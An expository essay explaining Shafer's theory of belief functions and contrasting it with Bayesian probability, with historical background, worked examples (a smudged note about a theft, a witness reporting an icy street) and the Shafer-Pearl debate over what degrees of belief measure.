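# Shafer's belief functions and Bayesian probability as measures of evidential support

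## Two ways of putting a number on evidence

The theory of belief functions, often called Dempster-Shafer theory, is a mathematical method for stating how strongly evidence supports a claim. The American statistician Glenn Shafer set it out in a 1976 book, building on ideas that the Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster had published in the 1960s. Shafer meant it as an alternative to the much more widely accepted Bayesian theory, in which a person expresses uncertainty in ordinary probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The theories differ in how they treat belief that the evidence does not settle. Bayesians divide all of it among the possibilities, while Shafer allows a person to leave some of it unassigned.

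In *Two Theories of Probability* (1981), Shafer gives an example about his own house in Kansas. An elderly neighbour told him that it had once been the office of a small gravel quarry, and remnants of the quarry lay nearby. But the neighbour was unsure and his memory had declined, so Shafer committed only 0.2 of his belief to the claim. He committed none to its denial, because he had no evidence against the claim, and left the other 0.8 uncommitted.

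A Bayesian who gives the claim 0.2 must give its denial 0.8, even though nobody has said anything in the denial's favour. In practice, few Bayesians would choose 0.2 just because the neighbour hesitated. They would also consider how plausible the story was before he told it, and might well end up above one half. So it would be a mistake to read Shafer's 0.2 as a low estimate of the probability that the neighbour is right. Most of the dispute between the two theories is about what each number measures and what a person must know or judge to supply it.

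### Frames and additive probabilities

Both theories begin with a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Shafer calls such a list a frame of discernment, or frame. Barnett (1981) explains the idea with a die in *Computational Methods for A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. The frame has six members, one for each face. A proposition is a set of these members, so "the number is even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. The proposition is true if its set contains the true possibility. Six possibilities give 64 sets, including the empty set, which cannot contain the true possibility, and the whole frame, which must. One proposition implies another when its set lies inside the other's, as {2} lies inside {2, 4, 6}.

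Somebody has to choose the list of possibilities, and the choice matters. One can always split a possibility into finer ones, and Shafer picked the word "discernment" to convey that a finer frame discerns more propositions. The frame also has to be fine enough for the evidence to bear on it. Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), an account of how he came to write the book, uses a Sherlock Holmes case as an example. If there are signs of an inside job, Holmes needs a frame that separates burglars who belonged to the household from those who did not. He could not express that evidence on a frame that sorted suspects only into tall and short.

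A probability measure P gives every set in the frame a number between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0, the whole frame gets 1, and for any two sets A and B with no member in common

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

This last property is additivity. A claim and its opposite have no member in common and together fill the frame, so their probabilities must sum to one, which is why a Bayesian who gives one of them 0.2 must give the other 0.8. Additivity also means that anyone who gives "even" a probability must be ready to say how much of it belongs to 2, how much to 4 and how much to 6, because the probability of the set is the sum of those three. This is easy for a fair die, but Barnett writes that "we are stuck" if we don't know that the die is fair.

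Shafer weakens the equation to an inequality. Writing Bel(A) for the degree of belief in A, he requires, for sets with no member in common,

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B),

along with a more general condition of the same kind for any number of sets, overlapping or not, which Liu and Yager, in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, state in full. The neighbour's report satisfies it: the house certainly either was or was not the quarry's office, so the left side is 1, and the right side is 0.2 + 0. Ordinary probabilities satisfy it too, with equality throughout, so mathematically they are a special case of belief functions. That alone doesn't show that the wider class is any use. For that we need a reason to think that good judgements about evidence sometimes fall outside the special case.

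### Conditioning and Bayes' theorem

For learning from evidence, the Bayesian theory has one basic rule. Suppose a person learns that E is true, and learns nothing else. They strike out every possibility in which E is false and rescale what remains so that it again sums to one. The new probability of A, written P(A|E) and read "the probability of A given E", is

P(A|E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

This is conditioning, and it requires a frame that includes E as a proposition alongside A. For the quarry story, the frame needs at least four possibilities, because the house either was the office or wasn't, and in each case the neighbour either tells the story or doesn't.

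If we write the same formula for the opposite of A and divide one by the other, P(E) cancels. What is left is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

P(A|E) / P(not A|E) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E|A) / P(E|not A)].

The left side is the posterior odds on A, after taking E into account. The first factor on the right is the prior odds on A, before taking E into account, and P(A) is the prior probability. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable E is if A is true than if A is false.

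With invented figures, a Bayesian could reach a probability of 0.2 that the house began as a quarry office as follows. Before the conversation, they think such houses are rare and give the idea a prior probability of 0.04, or odds of 1 to 24. They judge that the neighbour would tell the story with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 6. The posterior odds are therefore 6 to 24, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 0.2. The formula for conditioning gives the same answer. The probability that the story is both true and told is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, the probability that it is false and told is 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096, and 0.024 / 0.120 = 0.2.

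In the Bayesian calculation, the neighbour's report lowers the probability of the denial from 0.96 to 0.8 and makes the claim five times as probable as it was. The resulting 0.2 for the claim reflects everything the person knows, including how rare quarry offices are, whereas Shafer's 0.2 rests on the neighbour's report alone. The Bayesian number that concerns only the report is the likelihood ratio of 6.

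The odds form also has a practical advantage, which Shafer grants. Conditioning in its plain form requires the probability that the neighbour would say exactly what he said, with those pauses and in that tone. Nobody has much idea what that probability is, and it gets smaller the more such detail we count as part of the evidence. The odds form needs only the likelihood ratio, which doesn't seem to depend on how much detail we include, so a person has some hope of judging it.

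### Chances and beliefs

The chance of rolling a two with a fair die is 1/6. This is a fact about the die and the throw, and anyone can check it by throwing many times. Whether the house was a quarry office was settled long ago and can't be checked by repetition, so a number for it can only describe the state of knowledge of someone who is uncertain. The French mathematician Poisson drew this distinction in the nineteenth century, using "chance" for the objective notion and "probability" for the subjective one. In a treatise of 1843, his compatriot Cournot held that some probabilities are objective and others subjective, and that some propositions might have no numerical probability of any sort.

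Nobody disputes that chances add. If a sixth of a die's throws show a two and another sixth show a four, then a third show one or the other. The dispute is over whether numbers for belief must add too. In the decades before Shafer's book, the leading subjectivists, among them Bruno de Finetti and Jimmie Savage, argued that they must, since anyone whose numbers broke the rules of probability would have incoherent preferences among bets. Shafer recalls that, as a graduate student, he could accept the rules for frequencies and chances, but nothing had persuaded him that they also governed belief. He looked for older writers who had taken a different view.

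### From Hooper's witnesses to "Dempster-Shafer"

Non-additive measures of evidence predate Bayes. In 1699 George Hooper, an English clergyman, published rules for how much credit to give a report that several witnesses agree on or that has passed from one witness to another. A witness who is reliable with probability p justifies belief p in what they report, and the remaining 1 − p is not assigned to any particular claim, including the report's denial.

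The Swiss mathematician Jakob Bernoulli went further in the *Ars Conjectandi*, published in 1713, eight years after his death. The fourth part, translated into English by Oscar Sheynin as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005), calls probability a degree of certainty that differs from full certainty "as a part from the whole." Bernoulli then distinguishes mixed arguments from pure ones. Suppose someone in a quarrelling crowd dies of a sword wound, and witnesses at a distance saw that the killer wore black. Gracchus was one of four men there in black. This is a mixed argument, because it proves his guilt in one case out of four and his innocence in the other three. Under questioning, Gracchus turns pale. If a guilty conscience caused the pallor, it proves that he did it. If something else caused it, it proves nothing either way, because a guilty man may also turn pale for other reasons. Bernoulli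 calls this a pure argument. Like the neighbour's report, it gives some support to one side and none to the other.

Bernoulli's numbers for a thing and its opposite could also add up to more than one. In one of his examples, a thing has 2/3 of certainty and its opposite has 3/4. Shafer's inequality rules this out, so belief functions revive only part of what Bernoulli allowed.

In the second half of the eighteenth century Thomas Bayes, whose essay was published posthumously in 1764, and then Laplace established the method of conditioning additive probabilities, which became standard. Later writers honoured Bernoulli for the theorem now called the law of large numbers, which appears in the same fourth part, but according to Shafer they ignored his insistence that probability judgements cannot always be additive.

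Non-additive numbers came back through a problem in statistics. Bayes' theorem needs a prior, and in scientific work there is often no agreed one. In 1930 the British statistician R. A. Fisher proposed a method that does without a prior, the fiducial argument. Suppose a pair of scales errs by less than a gram in 95 weighings out of 100, and it now reads 50 grams. Fisher would in effect keep the 95 per cent figure after seeing the reading, and so conclude with probability 0.95 that the object weighs between 49 and 51 grams. This requires no prior for the weight, but it assumes that the reading itself gives no reason to revise one's opinion of the error. In harder problems the argument could also yield more than one answer. Most statisticians preferred the confidence intervals of Fisher's rival Jerzy Neyman, which at least had a clear definition.

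In the early 1960s Dempster took up the fiducial argument, which worked only for continuous measurements. With counts, such as the number of successes in ten trials, a single value of the underlying random quantity may be compatible with a range of answers to the question of interest. In papers published from 1966 to 1968, he assigned the probability to the range as a whole. Liu and Yager illustrate the idea with a scrap of newspaper that forecasts a blizzard for the next day. Someone who finds it regards the forecast as infallible and is 75 per cent certain that the newspaper is today's.

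If the newspaper is an old one, it has no bearing on tomorrow's weather. So 0.75 of the probability must go to a blizzard, and the other 0.25 may go either way. Dempster called the resulting bounds, 0.75 and 1, the lower and upper probabilities of a blizzard. For no blizzard they are 0 and 0.25. He also gave a rule for combining such figures from independent sources.

Shafer heard Dempster lecture at Harvard in the spring of 1971 and spent that summer studying Dempster's papers, which others had described to him as deep and hard to understand. Their calculus of belief interested him more than their statistics. In his dissertation, which he submitted at Princeton in 1973, he renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and gave them their own axioms. He changed the name because "lower probability" suggests a true probability somewhere above the bound, and he did not want to assume that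 there was one. His book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, followed in 1976. It began as an article about a mathematical conjecture, but few readers noticed the conjecture, and they instead took up the opening chapters, which gave them a plain vocabulary for partial belief and ignorance.

Apart from Dempster and Shafer, only one person published a journal article on belief functions in the 1970s. Then, in August 1981, three papers at an international conference on artificial intelligence in Vancouver drew on Shafer's book. People who built expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems such as diagnosis, needed a way to weigh uncertain evidence. Garvey, Lowrance and Fischler's *An Inference Technique for Integrating Knowledge from Disparate Sources* (1981) used a derivative of the theory to combine different kinds of information. Barnett headed a section of his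 paper "The Dempster-Shafer Theory", and the name came into common use. He wrote that he knew of no other method that works as well as Bayesian statistics when the necessary information is available, and he recommended the new theory for cases where knowledge is incomplete.

The theory soon entered artificial intelligence textbooks, but statisticians were less receptive. In their foreword to Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007), Dempster and Shafer conceded that the theory still had little acceptance in mathematical statistics, the field it came from, and that its users still disagreed about how to interpret it.

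## How belief functions assign support to sets of hypotheses

Shafer needed one number for his neighbour's report because it supported only one claim. Other evidence supports several overlapping claims. Suppose money has gone missing from an office and Ann, Bob or Cal must have taken it. A witness whom everybody trusts saw the thief and left a note, but rain has smudged it. An expert gives probability 0.3 to the reading "it was Ann", 0.2 to "it was a man" and 0.1 to "it wasn't Cal". The remaining 0.4 is the probability that the note has nothing to do with the theft.

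The frame is {Ann, Bob, Cal}. "It was a man" corresponds to the set {Bob, Cal}, and "it wasn't Cal" to {Ann, Bob}. If the note is about something else, it leaves all three suspects in play, so the 0.4 goes to the whole frame. The result is a mass function, written m:

m({Ann}) = 0.3
m({Bob, Cal}) = 0.2
m({Ann, Bob}) = 0.1
m({Ann, Bob, Cal}) = 0.4

In general, a mass function m divides one unit of belief among the non-empty subsets of the frame, and no mass can be negative. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, describes m(A) as the probability that the evidence supports exactly A and nothing more specific. The sets with positive mass are called the focal sets, and here there are four.

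A larger set can have less mass than a smaller one inside it. {Ann, Bob} has 0.1 here and {Ann} has 0.3, but this doesn't make "Ann or Bob" a less credible claim than "Ann". If it was Ann, then it was Ann or Bob, so the mass on {Ann} supports the wider claim too. To find the degree of belief in a set, we therefore add up all the mass on the set and on the sets inside it:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A.

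The plausibility of a set is the total mass on every set that shares at least one member with it:

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A.

The mass left out of Pl(A) is assigned to sets entirely outside A and so supports not A. Therefore Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

Only the reading "it was Ann" proves that Ann is the thief, so Bel({Ann}) = 0.3. Three of the four readings are compatible with her guilt, so Pl({Ann}) = 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. No reading proves that Bob did it, so Bel({Bob}) = 0. Only "it was Ann" rules him out, so Pl({Bob}) = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.7. The table's values for the other sets are calculated in the same way.

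| Set | m | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Ann} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| {Bob} | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| {Cal} | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| {Ann, Bob} | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| {Ann, Cal} | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| {Bob, Cal} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| {Ann, Bob, Cal} | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Bob and Cal both have a degree of belief of 0, but Cal is slightly less plausible, because the note may read "it wasn't Cal".

### Why the mass on a pair stays on the pair

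The 0.2 on {Bob, Cal} belongs to the pair as a whole, because the note, if it reads "it was a man", gives no hint as to which man. Splitting it into 0.1 for each man would add Bob's 0.1 to the degree of belief in {Ann, Bob}, raising it from 0.4 to 0.5. Since {Ann, Bob} is the claim that Cal is innocent, the reading "it was a man" would then be evidence in Cal's favour, which makes no sense.

Because mass can stay on a group, the degrees of belief in a claim and its opposite may add up to less than one. The degrees of belief in Ann's guilt and innocence are 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining 0.5 is the mass on {Ann, Bob} and on the whole frame. This mass supports neither her guilt nor her innocence, because both sets contain Ann and somebody else. It equals the gap between the plausibility of her guilt, 0.8, and the degree of belief in it, 0.3.

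Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, distinguishes lack of belief from disbelief. If the degree of belief that Ann is guilty is 0.3 and the degree of belief that she is innocent is 0.2, the lack of belief in her guilt is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while the disbelief in it is 0.2. With additive probabilities, lack of belief and disbelief are equal.

Dividing each mass among the members of its set produces a probability distribution. Ann's probability is 0.3, her degree of belief, if she receives as little as possible, and 0.8, her plausibility, if she receives as much as possible. Dempster proved in 1967 that the distributions produced this way are exactly those that give every set a probability between its Bel and Pl. Denœux calls this link purely formal, because the theory does not hold that one of these distributions is the correct one.

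### The axioms

It is also possible to define degrees of belief without mentioning mass. The axioms in Shafer's dissertation do this, and he took them from properties that Dempster had noticed in his lower probabilities. A function Bel, which gives every set in the frame a number between 0 and 1, is a belief function if it meets three conditions:

1. Bel(empty set) = 0.
2. Bel(whole frame) = 1.
3. For any sets A₁, …, Aₖ, however many there are,

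Bel(A₁ or … or Aₖ) ≥ Σ Bel(Aᵢ) − Σ Bel(Aᵢ and Aⱼ) + … + (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ Bel(A₁ and … and Aₖ).

The second sum runs over all pairs of the sets, the next over all triples, and so on with alternating signs. For two sets the third condition is

Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B).

The degree of belief that at least one of two claims is true must equal or exceed the sum of the degrees of belief in each claim, minus the degree of belief that both are true. For probabilities, the two quantities are always equal, a rule known as inclusion-exclusion.

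The inequality holds because its right-hand side includes only the masses of focal sets that lie inside A or inside B, each counted once, while its left-hand side also includes the mass of any focal set that lies inside A ∪ B but inside neither A nor B. If A = {Ann, Bob} and B = {Bob, Cal}, the right side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.6 and the left side is 1. The difference of 0.4 is the mass on the whole frame.

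The condition has to hold for three or more sets as well as for two. Suppose there are three suspects, and each pair has a degree of belief of 1/2 and each single suspect 0. These numbers satisfy the condition for any two sets. For all three pairs together, though, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2. Since no single suspect has any mass, each pair would need a mass of 1/2, but the masses must sum to 1.

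The axioms also exclude some numbers that are sensible as lower bounds on probabilities. In Denœux's example, somebody tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Heads has probability 1/2 on each toss. The probability of two heads could be as low as 0, if the second toss always comes out opposite to the first. The probability of at least one head could be as low as 1/2, if the second toss always matches the first. These lower bounds violate the inequality, which would require 1/2 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 − 0. So the lower bounds of a set of probabilities don't always form a belief function, although every belief function gives lower bounds on a set of probabilities.

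### Getting the masses back

Every function that satisfies the axioms comes from exactly one mass function, and a formula recovers it:

m(A) = sum of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) × Bel(B) over every set B contained in A,

where |A| is the number of members of A. We start with the degree of belief in A itself, subtract those of the sets with one member fewer, add those with two fewer, and carry on in this way. For {Ann, Bob} this gives 0.4 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.1. For the whole frame it gives 1 − (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) + (0.3 + 0 + 0) = 0.4. Both agree with the masses we started from.

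If the formula gives any set a negative mass, the original numbers were not degrees of belief in Shafer's sense. The person who gave 1/2 to each pair of suspects would get a mass of 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 on the whole frame. Since Pl follows from Bel by subtraction, anyone who knows one of m, Bel and Pl for every set can work out the other two.

### Special types of belief function

The simplest belief function, called the vacuous belief function, puts all its mass on the whole frame and represents having no evidence. It gives every smaller set a degree of belief of 0 and every non-empty set a plausibility of 1. If all the mass is instead on one smaller set, we have learned for certain that the truth lies in that set, and nothing else.

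A simple support function puts mass s on one set and the remaining 1 − s on the whole frame. Shafer's reading of his neighbour's story was of this type, with s = 0.2. In Denœux's *Statistics and Machine Learning using belief functions* (2017), a temperature sensor reports a range of 20 to 22 degrees and has a 0.1 probability of being broken, in which case its output is arbitrary. The range gets mass 0.9 and the whole frame gets 0.1. Any wider range that includes 20 to 22, such as 15 to 25, also has a degree of belief of 0.9, except the whole frame, which has 1. A range that leaves out any part of 20 to 22 has a degree of belief of 0.

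In a consonant, or nested, belief function, each focal set contains the next smaller one. The note about the theft would give a consonant belief function if the reading "it was a man" were ruled out and its 0.2 went to the whole frame instead. {Ann} would then have 0.3, {Ann, Bob} 0.1 and the whole frame 0.6. A consonant belief function never supports both a claim and its opposite, because the two share no hypotheses, so a focal set inside one cannot contain a focal set inside the other.

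The plausibilities of the single possibilities also determine everything else, because the plausibility of any set equals that of its most plausible member. Ann, Bob and Cal would have plausibilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.6, so {Bob, Cal} would have 0.7. The masses are the differences between successive plausibilities: 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for {Ann} and 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 for {Ann, Bob}, with the remaining 0.6 for the whole frame. Lotfi Zadeh's possibility theory, which grew out of work on fuzzy sets, uses the same kind of measure.

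A Bayesian belief function has all its mass on single possibilities. If Ann has mass 0.5, Bob 0.3 and Cal 0.2, no mass is assigned to a set of more than one suspect, so the degree of belief in each set equals its plausibility, and degrees of belief add as probabilities do. Conversely, any probability distribution on the frame becomes a mass function if we give each possibility its probability as mass.

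Shafer did not regard Bayesian belief functions as typical. He suspected that evidence, analysed in enough detail, might break down into items as simple as the testimony of one of Hooper's witnesses, each with its own simple support function. As Cuzzolin explains, a belief function can arise from a finite number of such items only if the union of its focal sets is itself a focal set. The theft note meets this condition, because the union of its focal sets is the whole frame, which has mass 0.4. A probability distribution over two or more possibilities does not, because it gives no mass to any set of more than one possibility. It can only be the limit of a sequence of belief functions in which the evidence for each possibility grows without end.

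Shafer's book treats ordinary probabilities as a marginal case, as beliefs that no finite body of evidence could produce. But this depends on his view of what evidence consists of, and a Bayesian who starts from a prior doesn't need to accept that all support comes from evidence of that kind.

### How many numbers a mass function takes

A frame with n possibilities has 2ⁿ subsets. The empty set always has mass 0 and the other masses sum to one, so a belief function can require up to 2ⁿ − 2 numbers, while a probability distribution requires only n − 1. For three suspects that is 6 numbers against 2, for ten it is 1,022 against 9, and for twenty it is more than a million against 19.

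Denœux writes that asking an expert for every mass is usually not feasible unless the frame is very small. A single item of evidence rarely requires so many. The sensor example needed one number and a choice of set, and the theft note example needed three numbers. A nested belief function needs at most n − 1 numbers once the n possibilities are ordered. Another approach is to ask for a few degrees of belief or plausibility and adopt the least informative belief function that agrees with them.

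Computing is also easier with few focal sets. The work of directly combining two mass functions grows with the number of focal sets in the first, times the number in the second, times the size of the frame. With ten possibilities and four focal sets in each function, that product is 160. If every non-empty set were a focal set, it would be over ten million.

When there are too many focal sets, we can keep those with the largest masses and merge the rest into their union. If we keep two of the note's four focal sets, the whole frame and {Ann}, then {Bob, Cal} and {Ann, Bob} merge into the whole frame, which now has mass 0.7. The degree of belief that the thief is a man drops from 0.2 to 0, and Ann's plausibility rises from 0.8 to 1. Merging loses some of the evidence, but it never raises the degree of belief in any claim.

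The count of 9 against 1,022 covers only the numbers placed on the hypotheses themselves. A Bayesian must also judge how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

### Refining and coarsening a frame

An investigator may want to know who the thief was and whether they came in by the door or the window. The investigator can split each suspect into two possibilities, such as "Ann, by the door", which gives a frame of six. Shafer calls the finer frame a refinement of the original, and the original a coarsening of the finer one. Each mass then moves from its old set to the set of all the finer possibilities that came from that set, so the 0.3 on {Ann} goes to the pair "Ann, by the door" and "Ann, by the window". The degree of belief in Ann's guilt is still 0.3, and the degree of belief that she used the door is 0, as it should be, because the note doesn't mention the way in. A probability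 distribution does not stay a probability distribution under this operation. If Ann has probability 0.5, a Bayesian has to decide how much of it belongs to the door.

Moving to a coarser frame can lose information. Suppose the police only want to know whether the thief was a woman or a man. Each mass moves to the set of coarser possibilities that overlap its old set. The 0.3 on {Ann} moves to {woman}, and the 0.2 on {Bob, Cal} moves to {man}. {Ann, Bob} overlaps both, so its 0.1 joins the 0.4 on the whole frame. Keeping only the coarser possibilities that lie entirely inside the old set would instead turn {Ann, Bob} into {woman}, because it contains the only woman but just one of the two men. Evidence that the thief wasn't Cal would then be treated as evidence that the thief was a woman.

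If the police later return to the frame of three suspects, they won't get the original table back. The 0.1 that was on {Ann, Bob} is now on the whole frame, so the degree of belief in {Ann, Bob} falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and Cal's plausibility rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

It is therefore safer to combine evidence before making the frame coarser. Suppose one clue proves that the thief wasn't Cal and another proves that it wasn't Bob. Together they prove that it was Ann, and so that the thief was a woman. But on the frame {woman, man}, each clue alone is compatible with both answers, so combining them there leaves the question open. In practice, a finer frame is needed when sources differ in detail. Denœux mentions road-scene systems in which one detector can only tell whether an object is a pedestrian, while others distinguish kinds of vehicle.

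Refinement only splits possibilities that are already in the frame. If it turns out that Dan also had a key to the office, the investigator has to add a possibility and reconsider each reading of the note. "It wasn't Cal" now leaves Ann, Bob and Dan, so the degree of belief in {Ann, Bob} falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Denœux doubts that we can always be sure a frame contains the true answer, and points out that many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw the scenario that occurred.

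## What the number means: evidence proving a claim, or the claim being true

The smudged note gave a degree of belief of 0.3 in Ann's guilt, meaning a 0.3 probability that the note proves she did it. A Bayesian who studied the case might also arrive at 0.3, but as the probability that she did it.

Shafer's *Constructive Probability* (1981) explains the difference. Shafer rejects the idea that people already have exact degrees of belief and only have to report them. In his view, they construct a number by comparing their evidence with canonical examples, which are standard cases where known chances make it clear what the number should be. These examples serve as a scale, so the actual evidence only has to match one of them in strength and need not involve a game of chance. Bayesian probability and belief functions use different scales.

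### Chance in the truth and chance in the message

In the Bayesian examples, chance decides which hypothesis is true, as in a repeatable game with a known chance for each outcome. A person who gives a claim a probability of 0.3 judges that their evidence supports it as strongly as if they knew that such a game makes the claim true 30 per cent of the time. They don't have to believe that any game took place.

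In Shafer's examples, chance decides what the evidence means. Somebody writes down a true statement, picks a code at random from a list, and sends us the statement in that code. We know the list and the chance of each code, but not which one the sender picked. We decode the message with each code in turn, and each gives a statement of the form "the truth lies in A", where A is some set of possibilities. The mass m(A) is the total chance of the codes that give exactly A. Bel(A) is the total chance of the codes that give A or something that implies A. The note about the theft fits this pattern, with the expert's readings in place of the codes. The expert's probabilities were about what the note said, not about who steals money.

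Shafer also adapts an example from the eighteenth-century mathematician J. H. Lambert. Suppose every member of a club is a doctor. A device displays a true statement with chance 0.7 and a false one with chance 0.3, and it displays "Jones is a member". If the statement is true, Jones is a doctor. If it is false, Jones is not a member, but he may still be a doctor. So the degree of belief that he is a doctor is 0.7, and the degree of belief that he isn't is 0. The 0.7 is the chance that the argument for the claim is sound, not the chance that the claim is true.

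### The witness and the icy street

Shafer (2013), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, applies both theories to a man called Fred, who says that the streets are slippery. In the version used here, he says that the street is icy. Judging from experience, about 80 per cent of Fred's statements are truthful reports of what he knows. The other 20 per cent are careless statements, in which he says whatever comes into his mind without regard to whether it is true.

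If Fred is being truthful, the street is icy, but if he is being careless, it may or may not be. So Bel(icy) = 0.8, Bel(not icy) = 0, and the remaining 0.2 is assigned to the whole frame.

A Bayesian who wants to use the figure of 80 per cent needs two more numbers. One is a prior probability of ice, p, which rests on everything except Fred's statement. The other is the chance q that Fred would say "icy" when he is being careless. If the street is icy, he says so with probability 0.8 + 0.2q, because a truthful Fred reports the ice and a careless one mentions it with chance q. If it is not icy, only a careless Fred would say that it is, and the probability is 0.2q. Bayes' theorem then gives

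P(icy | Fred says "icy") = p(0.8 + 0.2q) / (0.8p + 0.2q).

| Prior p | Probability of ice, q = 0.5 | Probability of ice, q = 1 | Probability that Fred was truthful, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In July, when the prior probability of ice is 0.01, a Bayesian still thinks the street is probably dry after hearing Fred. Shafer's 0.8 does not change with the season, because the weather would have to be added as separate evidence.

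As the last column of the table shows, the Bayesian also uses what Fred said to reconsider whether he was being truthful. When ice is rare, a truthful Fred rarely reports it, so a report of ice in July suggests that he was being careless. The Bayesian's probability that Fred was truthful stays at 0.8 only if p equals q, meaning that a truthful and a careless Fred were equally likely to say "icy". Shafer keeps the 0.8 he had before Fred spoke, much as Fisher kept his 95 per cent for the scales after seeing the reading.

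Shafer saw this issue in his coded-message example too. In a footnote to *Constructive Probability*, he accepts that someone might refuse to keep using the codes' original chances once the message has arrived. That person could treat the true statement as an unknown quantity and ask how probable the coded text would be under each possible value. Shafer replies that such a model does not seem very useful when there is no other evidence about the true statement.

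A person who does have a prior for ice can stay within Shafer's theory. They treat the prior as a Bayesian belief function and combine it with Fred's statement by Dempster's rule, the method for pooling independent items of evidence. The rule multiplies the masses. Ice and a truthful Fred get 0.8p, ice and a careless Fred get 0.2p, and no ice and a careless Fred get 0.2(1 − p). The remaining product, 0.8(1 − p), belongs to a truthful Fred who reports ice on a street that has none. That is a contradiction, so the rule discards it and rescales the others to sum to one. The degree of belief in ice is then

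p / (0.2 + 0.8p),

which is the Bayesian formula with q = 1. The assumption enters through the two products for a careless Fred. Dempster's rule leaves them at full size, while the Bayesian multiplies both by q, because a careless Fred might have said something else. In effect the rule treats him as a man who, when careless, says "icy" whatever the weather. If he is in fact unlikely to mention ice unprompted, his report deserves more weight than the rule gives it. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.1 the Bayesian probability of ice is 0.82, while Dempster's rule gives 0.36.

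For Shafer, which argument is better depends on the evidence behind p and q. If that evidence is good, he prefers the Bayesian argument because it takes more into account. If it is much weaker than the evidence behind the 80 per cent, he finds the belief function more convincing. He suspects that the weak point here is the other number, not the prior, on which debates about Bayesian methods usually centre. He defines that number slightly differently, as the chance that a careless remark happens to be accurate, which comes to the same thing when both are one half. Most people have some idea whether it is cold enough for ice, but few know how often a careless man's remarks turn out true by accident.

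Shafer calls misguided the objection that the Bayesian formula gives the correct probability even if nobody knows p or q. He argues that we can say there is a correct value only if we can compare the situation to a game of chance, and he thinks a careless Fred doesn't fit any such comparison. A Bayesian who treats probabilities as personal judgements can reply that it is always possible to make one, however rough. Shafer's complaint is that the quality of the answer then depends on a number with little evidence to support it.

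### Probability of provability

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, calls Bel a "probability of provability", which makes it an ordinary probability that a proof of the claim exists. Each way the evidence might turn out supplies a set of premises. If Fred is truthful, the premises include his statement, and it follows that there is ice. If he is careless, they include nothing about the street, so they prove neither that there is ice nor that there isn't. The premises that prove ice have probability 0.8, and no premises prove its absence.

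He objects that we seldom want this probability. Somebody repairing a circuit wants to know how probable it is that a component is faulty, not how probable it is that the component must be faulty for lack of any other explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspection has a probability of 0.1 of having proved that the fault is in component A, and otherwise shows only that it is in A or B. Then Bel(A) is 0.1. If parts like A fail nine times as often as parts like B, the probability that A is faulty is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. An engineer who replaced only the parts that the inspection had probably proved faulty would leave A in place.

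In this case, though, a user of belief functions can add the failure rates as a second item of evidence. Dempster's rule then gives A a degree of belief of 0.90 / 0.99, or 0.91 again. So the objection applies to anyone who stops at the inspection when the failure rates are available. Without them, the Bayesian has no good basis for 0.91 either.

Pearl looked for cases in which the probability of a proof is the right thing to ask about. One is a construction project in which several resources may become unavailable. A manager may reasonably want to know how probable it is that the shortages will force a change of design, as opposed to the builders choosing one for convenience. But Dempster's rule discards contradictory combinations as impossible, and in this case a contradiction means that the project can't meet all its constraints, which can happen. In diagnosis, Pearl thought it made sense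 to discard contradictions but saw little reason to ask about proofs. The only example he found that fits on both counts is somebody asking, years after the project, how probable it is that a certain decision had to be made.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer answers that he uses degrees of belief because sometimes nobody can construct a convincing direct probability, not because he prefers degrees of belief. If the evidence supplies every probability a full model needs, he finds Pearl's question "very cogent".

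Shafer also dislikes the word "provability", because it suggests an event that happens with a certain frequency. In his example, a woman called Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90 per cent of the time when speaking about other things, so his degree of belief is 0.9. This doesn't mean that such witnesses will prove 90 per cent of the time that a tree has fallen on his car. The 90 per cent is a frequency among witnesses, and only Betty's statement, which applies on this one occasion, links it to the tree. Shafer calls this kind of link transitory.

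Pearl disagrees in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*. He argues that a proof always starts from the evidence actually observed, so nobody needs to imagine a lifetime of witnesses talking about trees, and that how often the evidence proves the claim follows from how often Betty is reliable. He also finds the distinction between transitory and permanent links hard to apply, because even in Betty's case, it is permanently true that an unreliable witness may be right or wrong.

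Pearl seems to have the stronger case on the word "provability", since his description reproduces Shafer's number exactly. It is harder to decide whether the probability that Betty is reliable should stay at 90 per cent once we hear what she says. If she reported that an elephant had fallen on the car, few people would still trust her at 0.9. Shafer can treat the rarity of falling elephants as separate evidence, and Dempster's rule will then lower the degree of belief that she is reliable. But he leaves out q, which is how likely an unreliable witness would be to come up with that story.

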